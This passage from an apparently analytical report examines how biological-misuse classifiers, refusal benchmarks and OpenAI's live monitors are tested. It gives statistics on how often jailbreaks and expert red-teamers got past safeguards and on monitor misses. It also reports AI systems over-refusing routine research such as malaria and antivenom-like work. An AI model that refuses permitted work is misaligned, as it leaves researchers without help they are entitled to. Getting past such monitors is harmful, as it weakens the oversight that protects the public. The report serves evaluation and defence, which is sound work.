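In another version of the test, the agent judges whether someone should accept the task, rather than doing it itself. To pass a red-team task, it has to refuse and name at least one risk that a human reviewer had assigned. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks in this version, compared with 13% when given them as ordinary requests. Wintermute and colleagues call the improvement preliminary, and it amounts to no more than about three tasks out of 46.

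### Six open classifiers on the same tasks

Outsiders cannot see inside a provider's filter to tell which part blocked a request. LatchBio, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, therefore tested six openly available classifiers on 33 red-team and 40 routine tasks in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. It pasted each task's data into the prompt, ran every classifier three times and took the majority verdict. The table shows three of the classifiers, with exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

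| Classifier | Threats caught (of 33) | 95% interval | Routine tasks refused (of 40) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 (76%) | 58% to 89% | 22 (55%) | 38% to 71% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 (24%) | 11% to 42% | 11 (28%) | 15% to 44% |
| Nemotron | 3 (9%) | 2% to 24% | 5 (12%) | 4% to 27% |

Llama Guard 4 flagged threats 21 percentage points more often than routine tasks. The approximate 95% interval for that difference is about zero to 42 points, so even the best classifier in the test may have had almost no ability to tell the two apart. The other two classifiers in the table flagged routine tasks slightly more often than threats.

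LatchBio also ranks the classifiers by the share of all 73 verdicts that were correct. This is a poor measure here, because a classifier that accepted everything would score 55%. Nemotron's published score, about 28%, also conflicts with its catch and refusal rates, which imply 38 correct verdicts out of 73, or 52%.

Shieldstral, a classifier from the French developer Mistral, gives each text a score, so its results depend on the threshold. At the most aggressive threshold that LatchBio reports, it caught 24% of the threats and refused more than half of the routine tasks. The area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate (AUC) summarises all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen threat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen routine task. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores average 0.5.

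Shieldstral's AUC was 0.41. Pairing each of the 33 threats with each of the 40 routine tasks gives 1,320 pairs, and Shieldstral scored the threat higher in only about 540 of them. LatchBio concludes that Shieldstral ranks threats and routine tasks backwards, but by a standard approximation the 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.54, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance. The test shows that Shieldstral was not useful on these tasks, but not that it reliably scores routine tasks above threats.

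The classifiers often gave wrong reasons. Llama Guard 4 cited its weapons category 34 times on routine work and only three times on threats. These numbers presumably count single runs, of which there were 120 on routine work and 99 on threats. It caught the threats mainly under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the prompts contained scripts or sequence files. If so, its 76% recall may not hold for threats without such files.

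Most of these classifiers were not designed to screen for biological misuse. Only Llama Guard 4 lists biological weapons among its harms, and four of the six could not take a written policy. None of the six had tools for analysing the biological data, and WildGuard sometimes answered long sequences with gibberish. LatchBio acknowledges the mismatch but argues that biological weapons are a central concern for AI developers. That is a fair reason to run the test, but the result doesn't measure what a classifier built for biology could do. LatchBio also notes that commercial systems have other layers of protection.

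The labels are also open to question. LatchBio counts every refusal of a routine task as an error, whereas Wintermute and colleagues say that routine tasks are not perfectly safe and each developer may set its own limit. The policy LatchBio gave gpt-oss-safeguard exempts defensive work only if it gives no meaningful help towards dangerous biology. The classifier refused a task about controlling malaria because it classified the design as defensive but still likely to give such help. LatchBio scored the refusal as an error, although it follows from a reasonable reading of the policy.

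LatchBio and its partner, American Wetware, also have a stake in the outcome. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who co-wrote the benchmark, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his daily experience with frontier AI in bioengineering is "one of frustration". People who find safeguards obstructive may tend to pick routine tasks that trigger them. Only two of the 107 tasks are public, so outsiders cannot easily check the selection.

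### Why a refusal rate can rank models wrongly

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse the right prompts, since a model that refuses everything has perfect recall. It uses 141 prompts in 47 matched bundles. Each bundle poses one protein-design task three times, each time with a different target protein. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the "dual-use" version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The benchmark assigns these tiers by applying fixed rules to public databases, so no expert judged whether each request was harmful.

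Weidener and colleagues score models by Youden's *J*, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. *J* is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate. They also calculate *J* using 15 explicit requests for harmful help, which any well-behaved model should refuse, in place of the dual-use prompts.

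| Model | Refusals, all prompts | Refusals, benign | Refusals, dual-use | *J*, dual-use prompts | *J*, 15 explicit requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

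Kimi K2.6 looks safest of the 19 models in the study when they are ranked by refusal rate, but it is near the bottom when they are ranked by *J* on the dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 is seventh by refusal rate and first by *J*. Claude Opus 4.7 refuses more than Opus 4.6, but nearly all of the additional refusals are of benign prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt.

*J* is the better measure, but it also depends on which prompts count as harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's *J* is 0.13 on the dual-use prompts and 0.92 on the explicit requests. The 0.92 is less certain than it looks because it rests on only 15 requests, each run five times. Weidener and colleagues count all 75 runs as independent, which gives a model that refused every time a 95% interval from 95% to 100% for its refusal rate. If the 15 requests are the independent units, the interval starts at 78%.

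RefusalBench's dual-use tier is the more doubtful standard. A published example from it requests a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and refusing it raises *J*. Wintermute and colleagues' published example of a routine task also requests proteins that bind to a toxin, this one from a snake, and they note that the task resembles antivenom research. A system that refused both requests would score a hit in RefusalBench and, if refusals of routine work count as errors, a false alarm in BioSecBench-Refusal. Each label follows from its benchmark's rules, so applying those rules more carefully would not remove the conflict.

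False-positive rates vary just as much with the choice of harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the harmless prompts in BioTIER and 77% of those in RefusalBench. Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain, because it refused over 90% of RefusalBench's requests about ordinary human proteins but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's riskier prompts. A filter on one route to the model or a fault in one of the tests might account for the difference.

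### How closely reviewers agree

If two biologists label the same conversations separately, the share on which they agree is easy to calculate but can mislead. Two reviewers who call nearly everything harmless will agree on most conversations even if they never pick out the same harmful one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected from two people who label at random but use each label as often as the real reviewers did, then

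kappa = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*).

In the invented examples below, two reviewers label 100 conversations and disagree on 20, with each of them calling ten of the 20 harmful.

| Both say harmful | They disagree | Both say harmless | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 20 | 75 | 80% | 74.5% | 0.22 |

In the first row, each reviewer calls 50 conversations harmful, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. In the second, each calls only 15 harmful, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85, or 74.5%. The reviewers still agree on 80% of the conversations, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement. The document-search assessors described earlier show the same effect. Their average figures imply agreement on about 91% of the documents but a kappa of only about 0.44.

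None of these benchmarks comes with a kappa for how well experts agree that a prompt is harmful. The agreement figures that exist are about answers:

| Benchmark | Basis of the labels | Review | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Experts' judgement | Three rounds, consensus required | About 96% among three language models, on whether an answer is a refusal |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Experts' judgement, published research for routine tasks | Internal peer review | None |
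| RefusalBench | Database rules | Manual checks on the 15 explicit requests | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.887 among three language models, on the type of answer |

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works with more than two raters, and this version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Weidener and colleagues also report a real kappa of 0.941 between a simple phrase-matching program and their panel of language models. The two agreed on 146 of 150 answers (97.3%), and the kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 55% by chance. This high agreement shows that a machine can recognise a refusal, but it doesn't measure whether refusing was right.

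In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) present the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, a set of 1,010 prompts covering stages from planning an attack to carrying it out. They kept prompts that ordinary web searches could not easily answer. In a pilot with one openly available model, 15 experts in microbiology, biosecurity or covert operations rated 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, hazard to the public, and how likely a user would be to accept them. Each expert read 200 to 400 answers, so an answer had roughly three to six readers.

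For each answer, Ackerman and colleagues took the median score on every scale, discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from it, and calculated a new median. Suppose three experts rate an answer's hazard as 2, 3 and 8 out of 10. The median is 3, so the method discards the 8, and the new median is 2.5. On the benchmark's scale, 2 means "almost certainly safe" and 8 means "probably not safe", and the expert who gave the 8 may be the only one who noticed the danger. Ackerman and colleagues report that discarding scores moved the medians by less than 2%, but this doesn't show that the experts agreed, because outlying scores barely affect a median. They name a Delphi process, in which experts revise their scores after seeing the group's, as a slower alternative.

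The pilot also shows why labellers have to read the answer as well as the prompt. The experts rated most answers as accurate, but only 17.8% scored at least 6 out of 10 for hazard, the level at which an answer raises some security concern. If labellers marked all 942 exchanges in a test corpus as harmful because of their prompts, its label purity by that standard would be about 18%.

### Consensus among authors and independent review

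When reviewers must reach consensus, they may agree on a better label than any of them would choose alone, but the finished benchmark doesn't record which prompts they disagreed about. BioTIER's reviewers also shared a project and a set of categories. Seven of the paper's authors wrote, reviewed, edited and approved prompts. Such colleagues will catch slips and unclear wording, but they are less likely to question how the project defines its categories. Outside organisations, including RAND, helped develop those categories, which partly guards against this problem.

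In an independent review, qualified people from outside the project would label the prompts without seeing the writers' labels or each other's. Their kappa would show how clear the policy is, and their disagreements with the writers would show which labels are in doubt. SecureBio's specialists and the BioSecBench-Refusal team could do this for each other by exchanging unlabelled prompts. BioTIER's confidential theme would be a good place to start.

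Review of this kind would still not show how closely the prompts resemble real ones. Marshall and colleagues describe BioTIER's prompts as representative of real use, but they report no comparison with real prompts. The red-team tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are fictional by design. Its routine tasks each correspond to published research, so its false-positive rates probably predict performance in real use better than its recall does. But an expert who adapts a published study for a benchmark may phrase the request quite differently from a researcher in the middle of a project.

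## Do generated conversations predict performance on real ones?

Even if every label in a synthetic corpus is correct, recall measured on it matches recall on real misuse only if the harmful synthetic conversations resemble real ones in the features the classifier uses, closely enough that the same share of each scores above the threshold.

Generated conversations need to match real ones only in the features that affect the classifier's decisions. If a classifier ignores spelling, leaving misspellings out of the test set doesn't change its measured recall. But a classifier that relies on users stating their purpose will do worse in use than on the test if real users seldom state it, even if the test prompts sound natural.

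### How the mix of requests decides the figure

Recall counts only harmful conversations, so a developer can add a million harmless ones to the test without changing it. What the harmful conversations look like matters a great deal. Suppose that classifier A catches 95% of explicit requests but only 40% of requests spread over many turns. If a share *w* of the harmful conversations are explicit, its recall is

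0.95*w* + 0.40(1 − *w*).

Classifier B catches 80% of the explicit requests and 70% of the others.

| Explicit requests among the harmful ones | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 79% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 71% |

The classifiers are the same in every row, and all the labels are correct. A has the higher recall only if more than two thirds of the harmful conversations are explicit. Someone who asks a generator mostly for explicit requests has therefore decided which classifier scores higher, probably without realizing it.

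A developer who knew how common each kind of request is in real misuse could weight the two figures to estimate A's recall on real misuse. Otherwise, the developer can say only that it is between 40% and 95%, and even that assumes each figure holds for real requests of the same kind.

The same effect appears outside biology, in the monitor for misbehaving coding agents described earlier. OpenAI reports that its recall was 100.0% and 99.1% on two constructed test sets. This was close to its recall on clearly severe real transcripts but well above its 69% recall on borderline ones.

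### The same classifiers on generated and human text

The most direct test is to score the same classifier on both generated and real text. The comparisons below cover general safety, hate speech and toxicity, so they apply to biological misuse screening only by analogy.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, studied conversations that become harmful gradually. Their synthetic test has eight user turns per conversation, with text that a language model paraphrased from a pool of 139 templates. Their second test has 750 harmful conversations, which they attribute to human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. All 972 have three user turns.

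Two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, both had an AUC of about 1.0 on the synthetic test. On the second test, Qwen3Guard's AUC was 0.997 and Llama Guard 3's was 0.695. The synthetic test was too easy to reveal this difference. Qwen3Guard's 0.997 may overstate how well it detects harm, however, because the harmful and harmless conversations come from different collections, and any difference between the collections can raise a classifier's score.

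CRA-Net, the classifier that Mishra and colleagues built and trained only on synthetic conversations, had an AUC of 0.919 on the second test. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUC on new text does not guarantee high recall at a threshold set on synthetic data. If every real conversation scored somewhat lower than a similar synthetic one, the order would stay the same, but many harmful conversations could fall below that threshold. A developer would need some real conversations to check recall.

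Which model generated a text can matter as much as whether a model or a human wrote it. For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups, and three researchers labelled the results. After removing refusals, the team tested eight hate-speech detectors on the remaining 7,838 texts. Google's Perspective had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.878 on GPT-3.5 text and 0.621 on GPT-4 text.

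F1 also depends on prevalence, which differed between the two sets, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Perspective's accuracy on the non-hateful texts alone does not depend on prevalence, and it fell from 81.5% to 46.3%. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts, against 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective apparently misclassified much of it as hate. An unchanged classifier can therefore score differently when a developer regenerates a benchmark with a newer model.

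A replication, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), also compared generated text with human posts and found that the detectors did much worse on the human posts. Unfamiliarity with human posts is unlikely to explain the gap, because developers trained several of the detectors on them. Different labellers worked on the two kinds of text, so part of the gap may come from the labels.

Human authorship does not guarantee a good match either. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, collected real user queries to an open-source chatbot and found that models trained on existing toxicity datasets, mostly from social media, performed poorly on them. Like social media users, biology experts who write benchmark prompts are in a different setting from people who want a chatbot's help.

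### Whether a synthetic test ranks systems correctly

A developer choosing between two classifiers only needs to know which is better, and synthetic data might rank them correctly even if it gets their scores wrong. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, tested this with six language models, which both generated the test sets and were evaluated on them. The tasks were recognising what a user wants (intent detection), rating how similar two sentences are, and finding names in text. Each task had two real datasets for comparison.

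Maheshwari and colleagues measured agreement between the real and synthetic rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. With six systems, a correlation of 0.94 means that two adjacent systems have swapped places. The table shows results averaged over the six generators. The typical gap is approximate because it is the square root of the mean squared difference they published.

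| Task and measure | Typical gap between real and synthetic scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, 7 possible intents (recall) | Under 7 points | 0.94 |
| Intent, 17 possible intents (recall) | About 22 points | 0.89 |
| Names in texts on literature (partial matches) | Under 7 points | 0.60 |
| Names in texts on politics (partial matches) | About 14 points | 0.20 |

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that synthetic data predicts relative performance better than absolute performance, and predicts less well on complex tasks. The second row fits the first half of that conclusion. In the third row, however, the synthetic scores are close to the real ones but the order is poor. This can happen when the systems perform almost equally, because a small error can then change their order. A synthetic test ranks systems most reliably when their performance is far apart.

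Biological misuse is probably closer to the complex tasks, since a classifier has to weigh purpose, detail and context together. Maheshwari and colleagues also gave each generator examples from the real dataset. Developers of misuse benchmarks often have no real harmful examples, so their rankings may well be less reliable than those in the study.

Later work on document search and question answering found similar results. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compares human and synthetic questions as tests of systems that look up documents before answering. The two kinds of questions ranked the systems with moderate to high agreement, with an average correlation of 0.84 on the best measure. But systems that read only the top document did clearly worse on most of the human question sets, and this weakness tended not to show up on the synthetic ones. For a misuse classifier, the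 equivalent would be a benchmark that misses weakness on long conversations.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports that search systems tend to score higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, and that systems built on GPT-4 have an advantage when GPT-4 wrote the queries or the labels. Maheshwari and colleagues had found little such bias in larger models, though GPT-4o showed more bias toward its own data than the smaller GPT-4o-mini did. Their advice to generate data with several models and average the results seems sensible either way. A classifier fine-tuned from the model that wrote the test would probably have some advantage on it.

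Synthetic tests can be harder than real ones. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested four models on detecting road debris in drone images. All four scored lower on synthetic images than on real ones, with more false positives, but they ranked in the same order. When the researchers repeatedly drew 76 of the 200 synthetic images, the best model came first every time, but the full ranking matched in only 71% of the draws. Images are a distant analogy for conversations, but the result means that a developer can't simply subtract a few points from a synthetic score on the assumption that the synthetic test was easier.

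### How simulated users differ from people

In tests of whole conversations, a language model usually plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this in customer service. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 airline and retail tasks to the same AI agent.

The simulators were wordier, politer and more forthcoming than people:

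- GPT-4o, one of the simulators, wrote short messages in 1.0% of its turns, and people in 29.0%.
- It was polite in 49.0% of turns, and people in 15.3%.
- UserLM-8b, a model built to imitate users, gave 4.8 order numbers or similar identifiers per turn, and people gave 2.6.

The agent succeeded on 63.6% of the tasks when working with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models fine-tuned to behave like users or people than with actual people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions, not to greater realism.

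Better chatbots were not reliably better at simulating users. On an index of resemblance to human users from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some features more human but lowered one simulator's score from 70.9 to 64.6. Telling a generator to add typing errors and curt replies might similarly make those features more realistic and others less so.

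By analogy, a simulated user with harmful intent may state the goal early and supply all the details in one message. Such a conversation would be easier to classify than one in which a person asks short questions and explains little. People seeking dangerous help also have a reason for concealment that airline customers lack, so the gap could be larger than in customer service. The study can't show whether it is, and its human participants were also paid to play a part.

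Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulators and a smaller one with people, then checking that the ranking and main conclusions hold in the smaller test. For biological misuse, vetted experts could play the users there. They would vary more than a single model does, though they might still not talk like real offenders.

### Traces that generators leave

Generated text is often repetitive. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) compares toxic text from language models with text from human datasets. One model, Qwen3-32B, used a single swear word over 15,000 times, more than twice as often as the most common term in the human data. The human data contained 390 different insults, and every synthetic set had less variety. Models trained on the synthetic text to rewrite toxic messages politely also did worse than one trained on human text. This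 evidence is about toxic text, but a generator asked for thousands of harmful biology requests might also reuse a few openings and excuses.

Repeating a phrase across harmful test conversations inflates recall if the classifier detects that phrase. Suppose 60% of the harmful test conversations contain a stock phrase, and the classifier flags all of those and half of the rest. Its recall on the test is 80%. If real users never write the phrase, its recall on their harmful conversations would be about 50%, even if every test label is correct.

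Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, show that such traces also pass into classifiers trained on generated text. They query a classifier and measure its confidence. A classifier trained on generated text tends to be more confident on generated queries and less confident on real ones. With 200 queries, they could tell whether a classifier's training data included synthetic text with an average accuracy of 86.8% across sentiment, news topic and spam tasks. If misuse classifiers behave similarly, a developer who trains and tests one on text from the same generator will measure it under the conditions that suit it best.

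The most damaging traces appear in only one class. Mishra and colleagues found one in CoSafe, the published collection that supplied their human attacks. In the original data, every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn, so a program that only counts turns gets an AUC of 1.0. They corrected this in their own test by using harmless conversations of equal length.

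Their synthetic benchmark has a different flaw. In one part, users gradually collect facts about a private person, while the harmless versions mention historical figures such as Marie Curie. The software that counts names can therefore find more of them in the harmless versions, which reverses one of the framework's warning signals. A trace can thus lower a score as well as raise it.

Developers can check for some of this without any real harmful conversations by comparing a classifier's false-positive rates on generated and real harmless conversations. If the rates differ, the classifier is responding to some difference between the two sets. The filter that Quan and colleagues tested would have failed this check, because it blocked many exam questions but hardly any generated harmless prompts. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because generated harmful text may contain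 traces of generation that generated harmless text lacks.

### Regenerating the last turn of real conversations

OpenAI uses a method that keeps most of the real conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in these steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent, deidentified conversations with the current model.
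2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
4. Have another language model label the answer for each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, apply the same labelling to real traffic and compare the rates.

The user's wording, the order of the turns and the mix of subjects all come from real conversations, and only the last answer is new. In one test, GPT-5.2 judged whether conversations came from production or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of regenerated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the items in conventional test suites. Those suites included exam questions and coding tasks, which are easy to recognise by their format, so the gap would probably be smaller with a well-made set of chats.

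The method aims to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production rates. Across several releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only one of these kinds of misbehaviour, disallowed content. For that kind, the method was right in 12 of 13 such cases and the prompts were right in seven. But for GPT-5.4 the method was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for a behaviour that actually occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, mostly because the test environment did not match the live one.

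OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a factor of 1.2, but on an easier test. That test compares GPT-5.5's real answers with answers that GPT-5.5 regenerated in the same conversations, so it doesn't account for changes in what users ask.

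None of these results measures a classifier's recall. A developer could get a realistic false-positive rate for the new model by running a misuse classifier on the regenerated conversations, but recall would be harder to estimate, for two reasons.

First, the same model labels the answers before and after release, so a forecast can be accurate even if the labels are wrong. If the model misses half of all violations, it will miss about half in both sets, and the two rates will still match. The GPT-5.6 card warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. To measure recall, a developer would need experts to check the labels, using the sampling methods described earlier.

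Second, there may be almost no harmful conversations to find. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The whole study used about 1.3 million conversations, so if one in a million were harmful, it would have included about one.

The sample also leaves out people who matter for misuse. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone planning misuse has good reason to refuse permission or choose a temporary chat. Because the method regenerates one answer, it also does not show how such a person would continue the conversation after getting more or less help from the new model.

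Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's traffic, but they can regenerate answers in public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations collected in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent production data. With WildChat, they also correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. This is a useful start for common misbehaviour, but a public collection is likely to have even fewer examples of serious biological misuse.

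### Attacks that have not yet appeared in traffic

People who test on generated conversations can reply that realism is the wrong standard for rare and severe harm. Past traffic contains only what users have already tried, but a safeguard also has to stop new attempts. OpenAI's own method uses past traffic, yet the company rates targeted tests as better for rare, severe risks. It says that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. The chance of it appearing at least once would be about 10%.

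*NodeSyn* (2026) offers some support from work on self-harm. Safety classifiers flagged responses to its structured synthetic queries as violations more often than responses to human-written or ordinary generated queries. The rates were low, between 0.06% and 4.21%, but the pattern held for every classifier tested. Deliberate construction can evidently reach cases that people writing test queries miss. The result is also a reason not to treat recall on such a set as a forecast of recall on real conversations, since the queries clearly differ from human ones in ways that affect the outcome.

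Real data can also test, to some extent, how a monitor handles unfamiliar behaviour. OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the instructions of its coding-agent monitor, then reran the monitor on labelled production transcripts from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of the severe cases at level 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, but it rated fewer than half at level 3 or higher, the levels that OpenAI's staff mainly review. A developer of a misuse classifier could do the same with a category of biological harm. This requires real examples of the category, so developers can test for an attack that has never appeared in traffic only with conversations written by a model or an expert.

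## Evidence from screening systems in use

OpenAI and Anthropic screen live conversations for biological misuse, and both publish some of their results. A figure from a working system can also rest on generated labels, even though it sounds more authoritative than one from a benchmark. False alarms are also much easier to find in live traffic than misses are.

### Two recall figures from one system

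In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run software, with the two-stage monitor mentioned earlier. Its topic classifier passes anything it recognises as biology to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI reports these results:

| Stage | Task | Test conversations | Labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other subjects | Similar to production traffic | Synthetic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
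| Reasoning monitor | Separate forbidden help from other biology | Chosen for difficulty | Given by biology experts, who calibrated their judgements against each other | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 95%, so the 96.0% is largely a design decision. About 4% of the conversations labelled as biology never reach the second stage, and the recall figure doesn't measure how many of those are harmful. If traffic includes 10,000 biology conversations, ten of them harmful, the classifier misses about 400, which could include all ten harmful conversations or none. Recall on harmful biology could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%. It is probably high for openly biological requests and lower for disguised ones.

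The reasoning monitor's 83.8% is its recall on harmful requests, but OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty, so its recall on ordinary harmful requests may well be higher.

Multiplying the two figures gives 80.4%, which looks like the recall of the whole system. The correct calculation would be

system recall = (share of harmful conversations that stage one passes on) × (share of those that stage two flags).

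The first published figure describes biology in general and the second describes a selection of hard cases, so neither is one of these terms. The system also checks user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers, so it has several chances to catch the same conversation. Real recall could be well above or well below 80%.

The precision figures are just as hard to apply to live use. Converting the monitor's 64.7% precision into a false-positive rate requires the share of test cases that were really forbidden, which OpenAI does not give. If half were, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the allowed cases; if a quarter were, about 15%. Both rates apply only to cases chosen for difficulty. OpenAI says that it accepted lower precision in exchange for higher recall, and that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

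### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports how the model's biological safeguards held up against expert attacks. It gives no recall or precision figures. Persistent experts could get past the model's own refusals, but the monitor identified the most important attacks, and the launch version blocked every serious one that OpenAI had verified. These results are reassuring about known attacks but don't estimate recall on new ones, since a developer can reach 100% on a list of known failures by fixing each of them.

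Three months later, the GPT-5.6 card again reported recall, but not precision. For biology, OpenAI reports recall of 94.8% for the whole two-stage system, 87.7% for prompts alone and 89.7% for the model's answers alone. The test set combines borderline cases from production traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators collected, and synthetic examples of behaviour not seen in production. Outside experts and OpenAI employees validated the examples. OpenAI describes the same kind of test for GPT-6 Astra.

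The rise from 83.8% in 2025 to 94.8% in 2026 does not show that the monitor improved, because the first figure is for one stage on hard cases and the second is for both stages on a different mixture. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples the newer test had, so nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval.

The three GPT-5.6 figures suggest that when the system misses a prompt, it is more likely to miss the answer too. The system misses 12.3% of prompts and 10.3% of answers. OpenAI does not define "overall", but that figure is higher than the other two, so it probably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the answer. On that reading, the system misses both in 5.2% of conversations, about four times the 1.3% expected if the misses were independent.

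OpenAI expects a serious attacker to need repeated help over weeks or months, so they would have to evade a monitor more than once. If a monitor caught 83.8% of harmful conversations and its misses were independent, a user would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting five of them past it. But one person's requests tend to resemble each other, so someone who evades the monitor once is likely to do so again. The real chance is between 1 in 9,000 and the 16% for a single conversation, but we can't tell where from the published figures.

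For an outside comparison, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, on BioTIER, the expert-written benchmark described earlier. OpenAI reports that the model refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. That is 29 points below the monitor's 94.8%, even though BioTIER counts both the model's own refusals and blocks. The two tests use different requests and, more importantly, different policies. BioTIER expects a model to refuse every request in its dual-use research set, while OpenAI blocks only what it considers high-risk. SecureBio also noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol gave varied considerably in risk, so not every answer was a dangerous failure.

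GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the same requests, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, nearly five times its predecessor's 1%.

### What attacks on the safeguards measure

The choice of test matters even more when attackers are involved. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe requests in OpenAI's standard biology test, but to only 10.3% of severe biology requests in a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.8% on the first test and 98.2% on the second. These figures measure the models' refusals, so the monitor might still have blocked many of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in actual use.

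How often GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse a real offender depends on how many offenders use attacks of this kind. No test set can measure that, so neither 94.3% nor 10.3% is an estimate of the real refusal rate. Astra's result is a large improvement on the test set, but the set is fixed and won't include new attacks that people develop in response.

When people test a system by attacking it, the number of failures depends on who judges the results. Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to obtain harmful help from it. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing. According to OpenAI, 16 of these 179 submissions exceeded its internal risk thresholds. For each of those 16, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided after manual review that the content was allowed.

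At most 15% of the 110 submissions that the testers called unsafe met OpenAI's standard. The testers had relevant expertise and had seen the whole conversations, while most labellers of synthetic corpora don't have both advantages. OpenAI may have been right to apply a stricter standard, because its thresholds concern severe harm. But if these submissions became the "harmful" half of a benchmark, the share of correct labels in that half would be at most 15% by OpenAI's standard and close to 100% by the testers' standard.

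### What a live refusal rate can show

Anthropic reports a 0.05% refusal rate for its newer classifiers, measured on live traffic. A synthetic corpus could not provide this figure, because a generator cannot reproduce everything that harmless users ask.

A company can estimate a false-positive rate from live traffic with hardly any labels. With prevalence *π*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, as before, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags is

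*F* = *πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*.

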